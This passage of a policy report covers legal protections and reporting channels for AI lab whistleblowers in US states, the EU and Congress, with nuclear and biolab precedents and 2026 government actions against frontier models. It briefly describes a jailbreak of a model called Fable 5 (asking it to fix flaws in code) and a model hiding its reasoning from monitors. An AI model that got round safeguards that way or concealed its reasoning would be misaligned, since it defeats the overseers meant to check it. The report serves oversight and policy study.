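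The attorney general can seek fines as large as New York's for failures such as hiding a critical incident or ignoring a published framework. The duty to have a framework doesn't start until 2028, so labs will have fewer duties to violate in the first year.

### The European Union

The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. People with a professional link to a company that provides a general-purpose AI model can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act. They can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous and exchange messages with the office through an encrypted inbox.

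The tool was available before the Whistleblower Directive began to cover the AI Act on 2 August 2026. Until then, someone who reported a breach of only the AI Act had no specific EU protection against retaliation, though they might have had some if the facts also involved product safety or data protection.

The directive protects far more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, shareholders, board members, job applicants, and colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation over the report. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe what they report is true, and they may go straight to an authority without telling the company. If the employer then harms them, it must prove it had another reason.

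The directive covers only breaches of EU law, but ignoring a serious danger can itself be a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", including risks to public health and safety. The act presumes that a model is in this class once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It is less clear whether the act applies to a model that a lab uses only internally and never places on the European market.

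The AI Office can also do more with a report than any American recipient. Since August 2026 the European Commission, of which it is part, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its availability on the market or withdraw it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An employee in San Francisco can use the tool too. But the directive works through the national laws of EU member states, so it probably wouldn't help if an American employer dismissed them.

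### Proposals in Congress

No federal law protects AI insiders as such. The most developed proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S.1792, which three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors anywhere in the country, and they could report any of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
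- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security

Federal courts have long interpreted the phrase "substantial and specific danger" because the Whistleblower Protection Act uses it in its protections for government employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a chief of the US Park Police had told the Washington Post that staff shortages were endangering the public. The appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was, and said that a danger that could arise only in speculative or improbable conditions would not qualify. In 2010 it held that her statement linking thinner patrols to traffic accidents qualified.

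An engineer with worrying test results for a model due out next month would have a good case under this standard, but Coxon, whose warning concerned the end of the decade, would have a poor one. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, likewise expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

Gitau and colleagues argue that the bill's words "failure to appropriately respond" would make an employee prove both that the danger exists and that the company handled it badly. An employer could point to any response, however superficial, and claim that the report was unprotected. They recommend deleting the words, which would probably not weaken the bill.

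S.1792 protects reports to "the appropriate regulatory official", the US attorney general, any regulatory or law enforcement agency, and any member or committee of Congress. It also protects reports to managers. The National Security Agency is neither a regulator nor a law enforcement agency, so an employee who reported a security flaw to it might have no protection, even though the bill lists national security among the dangers it covers.

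An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to a federal court if the department had not ruled within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive them or force the dispute into arbitration. Back pay may not make up for what a lab engineer would lose, since so much of their pay is in shares. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity and to cover researchers at outside evaluation organisations, who often have no contract of their own with the lab whose model they test.

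In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin proposes extending whistleblower protection to reports that a company breached its internal safety protocols. SB 53 already covers such reports for Californians, but only when the company broke a promise in its published framework.

In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Tech Policy Press called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. It also said the amendment extended the protections to contractors, though the 2025 bill already covered them.

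The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has similar recipients and remedies, but it defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law, which leaves out dangers that break no law. Another clause protects disclosures of the kinds listed in the Whistleblower Protection Act, which include substantial and specific dangers. That list was written for government employees, and a court might not apply it to a private lab.

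The draft would also bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but would exempt laws of general applicability. That exemption should cover New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act. It might not cover SB 53, so Californian employees could lose their protection for reporting dangers and have only this uncertain clause in its place.

Three newer proposals would change who receives a report. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where employees could presumably report concerns to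 them in person.

Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

### A danger that breaks no law

Bullock and Arnold describe a lab whose tests show that its new model, with a little prompting, will plan and carry out cyberattacks. Evaluators expect such attacks to cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The lab adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, and it misrepresents the test results in public.

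When Bullock and Arnold published this example in June 2025, they doubted that the law would protect an employee who reported the results to the government. SB 53 has since improved the employee's position in California by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk a violation. Suppose that the lab says nothing false, follows its published framework and breaks no other American law, but a product engineer who has seen the results wants to warn an official before the release.

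| Where the engineer works | Protected? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not | The engineer has no risk role, a person directs the attacks, and the expected damage is far below $1 billion |
| New York | Probably | A reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger is enough, though the engineer should usually tell the company first |
| Illinois | Probably | SB 315 does not help, but the general Whistleblower Act requires only a good-faith belief |
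| An EU country | Probably | Releasing the model with poor safeguards may itself breach the AI Act |
| Anywhere in the US, if S.1792 passes | Perhaps | The lab would argue that its safeguards were an appropriate response |

The engineer is worst off in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. Moving to the safety team would not help, because the danger would still fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. If the model could run the attacks without human oversight and the likely damage exceeded $1 billion, a safety researcher would be protected when reporting to the attorney general, but the product engineer still would not.

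A Californian engineer in this position should first have a lawyer read the lab's framework. Frameworks often contain commitments about cyberattacks, and if the release would break one, the engineer can report that violation instead of a danger. The engineer's protection would then depend on how the company had worded its own commitments.

### Whether the offices can use a report

Even a protected report may achieve little if the recipient cannot understand it or act on it. The Institute for Law & AI sees both problems in California. Companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes and has no clear power to make a lab change its behaviour. Employees' warnings of catastrophic risk go to the attorney general or a federal authority, but no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The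 institute says both state offices need access to specialised expertise.

American state offices are much better placed to handle reports of violations than warnings about danger. An investigator needs no knowledge of machine learning to establish that a company missed a 15-day deadline or published a number that differs from the one in its files, but judging whether a model's safeguards are adequate is far harder. An insider who can document a violation should therefore put it first. A warning can still give these offices a lead, because the test results an employee describes may show that the company told the public something false.

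New York looks better prepared than California. Its new office can write rules, belongs to a department with almost a decade of experience in cybersecurity regulation, and will charge large developers for its running costs, as Davis Wright Tremaine reports. Illinois will charge them too. Its law requires officials to review incident reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional. The EU's AI Office has the widest powers and can draw on a scientific panel of independent experts, though its power to fine developers of general-purpose models is only four months old.

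There is very little evidence yet on how many people use these channels. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised, aggregated information on employees' reports every year from 2027. The annual reports due in New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029 will cover critical safety incidents, but neither state's law requires a separate count of reports from employees.

Older whistleblower programmes show that tips can be valuable to an agency able to act on them. The Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold. Luskin cites an analysis in which whistleblowers' tips accounted for about 70% of the money that the US government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023. These programmes have large staffs to investigate tips and pay people for successful ones. S.1792 and the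 state AI laws offer no such awards.

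## How regulators handled warnings about nuclear plants and biology laboratories

The offices that receive reports about AI are too new to have much of a record. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial reactors, has handled workers' safety concerns for half a century and publishes figures on the results. It has inspectors at every plant but still depends on workers' reports because no inspection programme could detect every hazard, as GAO's *Nuclear Employee Safety Concerns* (1997) explains.

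### From allegation to closure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the word "allegation" for any unproven claim that something is improper or inadequate at a site it regulates. A worker can make one by phone, email or letter, or by talking to an inspector. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations*, any NRC employee who receives an allegation must promptly pass it to a coordinator, who convenes a review board. The board can start an inspection or investigation, refer the matter to another agency, ask the company to look into it, or take no action if it decides none is necessary. If the public may be in immediate danger, the NRC tells the company to investigate and fix the problem at once. It aims to resolve simpler concerns within six months, and then tells the worker what it concluded.

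Asking the company is often the fastest way to get an answer, but it alerts managers that somebody has complained. NRC staff share the worker's name only with colleagues who need it, and the review board generally works without it. The NRC may still have to release the name, for instance to comply with a court order or protect public safety, and it can choose to do so when investigating deliberate wrongdoing.

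The NRC handles complaints of retaliation differently. It cannot investigate a dismissal without naming the worker to the employer, so it normally drops the matter if the worker insists on anonymity. It may first offer mediation, and if the two sides settle, it generally won't investigate. Otherwise its Office of Investigations interviews the worker and other witnesses. The NRC can punish a company that retaliated, but it cannot give the worker their job back or award lost pay.

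### Section 211

In 1978 Congress passed what is now section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which forbids nuclear employers to retaliate against workers who raise safety concerns with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or, since 1992, with the company itself. A worker has 180 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which is part of the Department of Labor. Under the section, the department can order reinstatement, back pay and damages.

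The burden of proof, set out in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, is as favourable to workers as the one in California's SB 53.

The department has sometimes been very slow. The law gave it 90 days to issue a final order, but GAO recounts that in 1993 the department's inspector general found 26 cases that had waited an average of seven and a half years at the last stage alone. The inspector general called the office responsible a "burial ground". The department later cleared the backlog, and Congress now lets workers go to federal court if they have no final decision within a year.

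### How many allegations hold up

The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* counts 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 in 2023. Each typically contains one to three concerns. Over the five years to 2024, the NRC substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of concerns about other users of nuclear material, such as fuel factories and hospitals.

Some concerns are too vague to check, so these rates don't mean that most of the workers were wrong. The rates also include concerns from the companies themselves, which in 2024 submitted 48% of the concerns about deliberate or careless rule-breaking, usually after an internal investigation.

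The NRC has acted on many allegations that few people outside the industry will have heard of. An NRC table running to June 2026 lists more than 30 reactor sites where substantiated allegations from outside the agency led it to find violations, issue orders or take other regulatory action.

The NRC's record on retaliation is much worse. By the end of April 2025 it had not substantiated any complaints from 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. In the Better Government Association's *'Nobody Really Cares'*, an NRC spokeswoman said no recent case had ended in a whistleblower's favour because the agency accepts complaints readily but needs far more evidence to find against a company. More than a quarter of the complaints over six years were settled privately before any investigation.

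Even when the NRC finds retaliation, it may later withdraw the finding. In 2020 it cited the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, for four violations. A licensing board threw out three of them the next year, and the agency then dropped the whole case (Pillsbury, *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA*, 2021). Speed is no longer the main problem. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* records 25 closed retaliation investigations and shows that the office finished every investigation within 12 months. A nuclear worker can reasonably expect the NRC to examine a hazard, but not to prove retaliation.

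### Saint Lucie

The NRC also uses the number of allegations as a warning sign. Each year it calculates the median number of allegations submitted by workers at each operating site, which was three in 2024. It looks more closely at any two-reactor site with more than three times the median. Saint Lucie in Florida had 20 allegations, up from four the year before, and Quad Cities in Illinois had 11.

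An NRC team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department at Saint Lucie and concluded that senior managers had created a "chilled work environment", in which most operators would not raise nuclear safety concerns with their superiors. The company made changes, and inspectors who returned in March 2025 found no new problems. Inspectors at Quad Cities spoke to 179 people and found them comfortable raising concerns.

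No worker at Saint Lucie had to go to a newspaper to start this review. The NRC closed all six of the site's retaliation complaints that year as unsubstantiated, but the workers who filed them may still have helped to expose the wider problem.

### George Galatis and Millstone

George Galatis was an engineer at Northeast Utilities, which ran three reactors at Millstone in Connecticut. In March 1992, according to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*, he was ordering a part for the system that cools spent fuel, which stays hot after use and has to sit in a deep pool of water. He needed to know how much heat the pool received, but the plant's safety report had no calculation for its actual refuelling practice. Millstone 1 routinely moved the entire reactor core into the pool, while the report gave about a third of a core as the normal load. Galatis calculated that the pool was receiving 23 million BTUs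 of heat, but engineers had analysed it for 8 million.

The plant also moved fuel too early. Its safety report assumed that operators would wait 250 hours after shutdown for the fuel to cool before moving a full core. Galatis later found logs showing that they had started after as little as 65 hours.

Galatis set out the problem in a memo in June 1992, and Northeast did nothing about it for three months. Over the next two years the company hired two consulting firms and a retired NRC official, all of whom eventually agreed with him, and the retired official suggested that the company reward him. In October 1993 Northeast reported to the NRC that the pool might have been unable to stay below its temperature limit, but left out at least seven refuellings in which it had moved fuel early. In April 1994 the NRC found a violation but did not formally cite it. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and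 Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999) states that the agency would have acted more severely had it known the extent of the practice.

Galatis also took his concerns to the NRC himself. Time reported that he waited four months to hear from an investigator, who then discussed the allegations with Northeast. The NRC called this breach of confidentiality "inadvertent". Galatis's colleague George Betancourt gave evidence to an NRC inspector in July 1995. Betancourt said that less than a week later a human resources officer told him he was not a team player and went through the company's termination policies, but she called his account "slanted".

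On 21 August 1995 Galatis and We the People, a group that supports nuclear whistleblowers, petitioned the NRC to suspend the plant's licence for 60 days and to reject a licence amendment that would make moving the full core a normal procedure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant* covered the petition that month. Galatis told the paper that upgrading the pool would cost $5 million to $15 million, while moving the full core at once saved about $18 million and 30 days of lost operation.

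The NRC replied in October that the petition fell outside the relevant rules. *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (Taylor, 1996) records that agency staff held a public meeting near the plant on 8 November and granted the amendment the next day, after checking the design and the company's new procedures.

By then the NRC's inspector general was investigating the agency itself, and he told Time that it had "completely failed". He found that its staff had known about the full-core transfers but had not realised that the transfers conflicted with the safety report.

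In January 1996 the NRC put Millstone on its Watch List of plants that needed special scrutiny. Unit 1 had stopped for refuelling in November 1995 and never ran again, and the other two units shut down early in 1996. Time put Galatis on its cover in March. In June the NRC barred all three reactors from restarting without its commissioners' approval, and it later ordered the company to hire an independent party to oversee how it handled employees' concerns. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, after repairs that cost at least $1 billion, according to Christianity Today. Galatis had left in 1996 with a severance agreement.

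In December 1997 the NRC (1997) proposed a fine of $2.1 million, its largest until then. Inspectors had found problems across all three Millstone units, including unreliable backup power and emergency cooling equipment. Nearly half of the fine was for failing to deal properly with known faults. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) also mentions three fines since 1993 for retaliating against Millstone employees, which had evidently not changed how managers behaved.

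The NRC did not rule on Galatis's original complaint until May 1999. It found that the company had moved fuel early in "careless disregard" of the rules during most refuellings between 1974 and 1991. It also decided that routinely moving the full core broke no rule, and said it encouraged the practice for safety reasons. The pool had never exceeded its temperature limit. The NRC imposed no separate fine, partly because the time limit had passed for most violations.

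Galatis was right about the early transfers and the missing analysis, but the NRC rejected his claim that the full-core transfers were illegal. That part of the ruling deserves some caution, because the agency was judging a practice that its own staff had tolerated for years. A follow-up NRC review found that nine sites besides Millstone, with 15 reactors in total, had to change their licensing terms or their handling of fuel.

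### How much the publicity mattered

When the Time cover appeared in March 1996, Unit 1 had already been off for four months and Millstone had been on the Watch List for about two, so the dates do not support the cover as the explanation for the shutdown. It may have made the NRC stricter about letting the reactors restart, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the inspections already under way.

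Publicity of other kinds came earlier and probably mattered more. Galatis's three years of internal memos and confidential reports had led to an uncited violation and an investigation that was still open. Within five months of his public petition, the inspector general had reported and the NRC had put Millstone on the Watch List. Members of Congress were also asking questions. In November 1995 Shirley Ann Jackson, who had become NRC chairman that July, wrote to Senator Joseph Lieberman that the agency should have paid attention to Millstone's refuelling sooner, and she ordered a review (NRC, 1995). As a new chairman, she may have been readier to admit this than the officials who had overseen the plant.

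The petition succeeded because Galatis could back it with records. The inspector general could compare the waiting time in the safety report with the actual one in the operators' logs, without having to trust either Galatis or the company.

### Karen Silkwood

Karen Silkwood was a laboratory technician at a Kerr-McGee factory in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel. In September 1974 she and two other members of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union went to Washington and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, about unsafe conditions there. She also believed the company was falsifying quality checks on fuel rods. Union staff wanted documents to prove it and arranged for her to meet David Burnham, a reporter at the New York Times.

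On 13 November, Silkwood died in a car crash on her way to that meeting. Earlier that month, tests had found plutonium on her body and in her home, and nobody has established how it got there. The state police thought she had fallen asleep at the wheel, while an investigator for the union thought another car had hit hers. The documents she was reportedly carrying were never found.

The AEC later confirmed many of the union's complaints at least partly, and Kerr-McGee closed the factory in 1975. Silkwood's estate sued over the contamination and won $10.5 million from a jury in 1979. The estate settled for $1.38 million in 1986, after an appeal that reached the Supreme Court.

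Silkwood died before she could deliver her evidence, so her case does not show whether the press would have achieved more than the AEC. But she had help that few AI lab employees have. Her union's staff knew which officials to approach, and she did not have to face them alone.

### Dependence on the industry

Regulatory capture is a regulator's tendency to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. The AEC's mandate created this problem, because Congress had told the agency both to promote and to regulate nuclear power. The Energy Reorganization Act, signed a month before Silkwood's death, split the agency and gave the NRC only the job of regulation.

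The NRC remained close to the industry after the split. Galatis found that Northeast's files contained a draft NRC inspection report on the spent fuel pool. Time reported that James Andersen, the NRC's project manager for Millstone 1, told the inspector general he had known since June 1993 that the full-core transfers were a problem but had not informed his superiors. The paper NRC staff prepared for their January 1996 briefing of the commissioners on Millstone listed a James W. Andersen, evidently the same man, as the contact.

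The inspector general found no evidence that NRC staff had conspired with the company to hide the practice, and blamed poor training. Inspectors' reliance on the company explains much of what happened, because they see only a sample of a plant's work and depend on the company's account of the rest. "Trust is fundamental to NRC's oversight program," the agency's regional administrator said in an NRC (1999) statement after Northeast pleaded guilty to 25 federal violations, including falsifying reactor operators' qualifications.

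Cost can also influence a regulator's judgement. Before Galatis came forward, two engineers had warned the NRC about spent fuel cooling at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC conceded that some of their points were valid, and in 1993 it sent a notice to 35 similar reactors, including Millstone 1. The notice required no action, Time reported. In 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection for cracks, and workers later found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the delay. The agency eventually proposed a $5.45 million fine, exceeding the previous record, set at Millstone, according to ENR's *NRC Proposes Record Fine Against Davis-Besse Plant's Operator*.

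Congress has since moved the NRC partway back towards the AEC's double role. Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300* explains that a 2024 law made helping to deploy nuclear energy an explicit part of the agency's mission, alongside safety. It is not yet clear whether this has made the agency slower to act on workers' concerns. Governments that want their AI companies to beat foreign rivals put their regulators under similar pressure.

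### Texas A&M

American laboratories must tell the government promptly if staff may have been exposed to a "select agent", a pathogen or toxin that the government controls because it could pose a severe threat. In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber used for experiments with airborne germs. Tests that year suggested that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university reported none of this to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which oversees such work.

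Edward Hammond, who ran a small watchdog group called the Sunshine Project, requested the university's accident records under Texas's public records law. In April 2007 the university reported the brucellosis case, more than a year late. In June Hammond published what he had learned about the Q fever exposures, and within days the CDC ordered the university to stop all work with select agents. CDC inspectors then found missing vials, unapproved experiments and people working without the required clearance. In 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

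The CDC already had strong powers and used them almost as soon as it learned of the infections. Its routine inspections had missed the infections, and people inside the university who knew about them had not reported them. Hammond could uncover them through a records request only because Texas A&M is a public university. He could not have made the same request to a pharmaceutical company or an AI lab.

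### McClain v. Pfizer

Becky McClain, a molecular biologist at Pfizer's research site in Groton, Connecticut, complained about safety in her laboratory. She came to believe that a genetically engineered virus a colleague had been handling at her workbench had made her ill. Pfizer dismissed her in 2005. She complained to OSHA, which rejected her case.

McClain then sued, and in 2010 a federal jury awarded her $1.37 million after finding that Pfizer had retaliated against her for raising concerns. The verdict did not settle how dangerous the laboratory was. The jury did not decide whether the virus had caused her illness, because the judge had removed that claim from the case.

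She won under Connecticut's whistleblower and free speech laws. The general federal law on workplace safety gives employees only 30 days to complain of retaliation, and they cannot sue under it if OSHA turns them down. If she had worked at a nuclear plant, section 211 would have given her 180 days and a way to take her case to federal court. A biologist in a state with weaker laws might have had no legal claim left after OSHA turned them down.

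### What AI regulators lack

No AI regulator has resident inspectors. NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts the NRC's basic programme at thousands of inspection hours a year for each reactor, and even that was not enough to catch the problems at Millstone. A state attorney general who receives a report about an AI lab has no inspector on site and must begin by asking the company for documents.

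AI labs also operate without a licence. Northeast could not restart its reactors until it had satisfied the NRC, so the company bore the cost of any delay. American state offices can fine a lab, but the lab can keep training and using its models while they investigate. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market comes closest to the NRC's, at least for released models.

A reactor's licence also gives insiders a fixed standard to report against. Galatis could point to a waiting time in a safety report on file with the NRC, and the company had to justify any departure from it. AI companies write their own safety frameworks and can revise them. An engineer who thinks a lab is cutting corners may find that the framework contains no number to compare with the logs, or that the company has changed it.

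The NRC could spot Saint Lucie by comparing it with dozens of other sites. Even with new powers, an AI regulator would have far fewer companies to compare, because only a handful train the most capable models. The NRC declines to publish allegation figures for most smaller nuclear businesses, because employers could more easily guess who had complained. Safety teams at AI labs can be small too, so publishing separate figures for each lab could expose the people who complained.

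## Telling intelligence and defence agencies

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline, a day after officials received a warning about one of them. The government used export controls, a national security power. No American safety regulator could have acted that fast, and most could not have stopped the models at all.

### How a warning gets in

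An employee who wants to warn a security agency has no dedicated way to do it. They can call the FBI, which takes tips from anyone; write to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems; or find an official through a colleague. The choice affects their legal protection. California and Illinois protect safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to "a federal authority", which could well include the NSA. The main bill in Congress would protect reports to the FBI but perhaps not to the NSA.

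The agency's specialists can then compare the warning with secret intelligence, consult other departments or question the company. If they believe the warning, they usually need someone else to act, because the NSA has no general power to stop a private company from training or releasing a model. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, the Pentagon can end contracts, and the FBI can investigate crimes and seek search warrants.

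The insider may never learn what the agency did with the report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells workers who raise concerns what it concluded, and European authorities have three months to give feedback. An intelligence agency has no comparable duty to a member of the public, and it can't share a classified assessment with someone who lacks a security clearance.

### Executive Order 14409

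President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary review of such models before release:

1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks.
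2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

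The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for AI models. It does not cover how an employee might report a concern. It deals with companies, and mentions "insider-risk" only as something to guard against when the government handles their models.

The White House finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but refused to publish it, although the order did not classify it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The threshold for covered models is classified, and officials share it with developers "as appropriate". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.

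Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework, citing people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments that limit employees' access and log who uses them. Such logs make theft harder, but they would also help a company identify who disclosed a problem.

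The framework leaves large gaps that an insider's report could fill. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release, so the government might never see a model that a lab uses only internally. The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that hides its reasoning from its monitors, as some lab employees described to Mills, could score low on it.

### The civilian testers

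The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models but has no power to block them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI's parent agency had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI is probably the best choice for an insider who wants to tell someone in government with technical expertise without going to an intelligence agency.

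CAISI has become less open, however. Officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The NSA now has a key role in the voluntary testing. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but would not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

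### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but added strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, or a way around those safeguards.

Amazon first told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They suggested he tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did so that day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes this account to two people familiar with Amazon. It also reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading lab's models. At least five other companies called senior officials that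 evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. A formal letter at 5:21 p.m. required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

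Even Jassy, who had access that ordinary employees lack, could not control what happened to his warning. He had raised a concern about the whole industry, but the government acted against one company. A Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan helps explain why. The NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls on Anthropic before Fable came out, so Jassy's warning gave officials another reason to do what the agency already wanted. It had sought the controls because Anthropic had widened access to Mythos and included a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Other press accounts identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied having such ties.

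### Was the danger real?

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the technique in Amazon's report was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that the government had provided only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests in which less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. Her assessment supports Anthropic's case, though Anthropic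 had given her the report.

Officials saw it differently. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he attributed such assessments to CAISI. The government has not published the evaluation. The jailbreak looks minor on the public evidence, but secret intelligence about who was trying to use Fable could have changed that judgement.

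### How the controls ended

On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Fable stayed offline. As of 29 June, the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved Fable's return, according to Capacity (2026). This suggests that they had a say in a decision that formally belonged to Commerce.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement on 30 June that the controls "are withdrawn". Fable returned the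 next day.

The warning led to a stronger safeguard within 19 days. It also led to customers around the world being cut off because of a technique that got Fable to provide little that other models would not.

### GPT-5.6 and the labs' encryption research

OpenAI briefed the government on GPT-5.6 for a month before launching the model on 26 June. At officials' request, it first released the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model, according to a report relayed in TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

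OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending against cyberattacks. The government did not need to issue a formal order. Two weeks earlier, it had shown what it could do to a company that resisted. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary process.

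A more secret case emerged in December. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, which protects data such as bank transfers and military messages. The labs had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration asked them to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. He also reported that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models.

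This is the best example so far of why an insider might choose a security agency. The NSA employs some of the world's leading cryptographers, who could understand the problem at once. Publishing the details could have shown other governments which research to steal, and intelligence officials feared that China might take the labs' work. The agency later warned the public in early December and issued guidance on upgrading encryption.

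The secrecy also meant that, for months, hospitals and banks did not know that replacing their encryption had become more urgent. That work can take years in a large organisation. A general warning to upgrade sooner need not have revealed any of the mathematics.

### What security agencies know about theft

Intelligence agencies are also well placed to judge whether foreign spies could steal a model. When Leopold Aschenbrenner complained about OpenAI's security, he could describe its weaknesses, but he could not know which ones a foreign service had noticed. An intelligence agency might know, and it could warn the company quietly.

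The agency must also protect the information it collects. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

### Powers without a statute

Congress has never passed a law on when the government may hold back an AI model for safety or security reasons. Officials have had to adapt laws written for other purposes, which is why the legal basis of the June controls is so uncertain.

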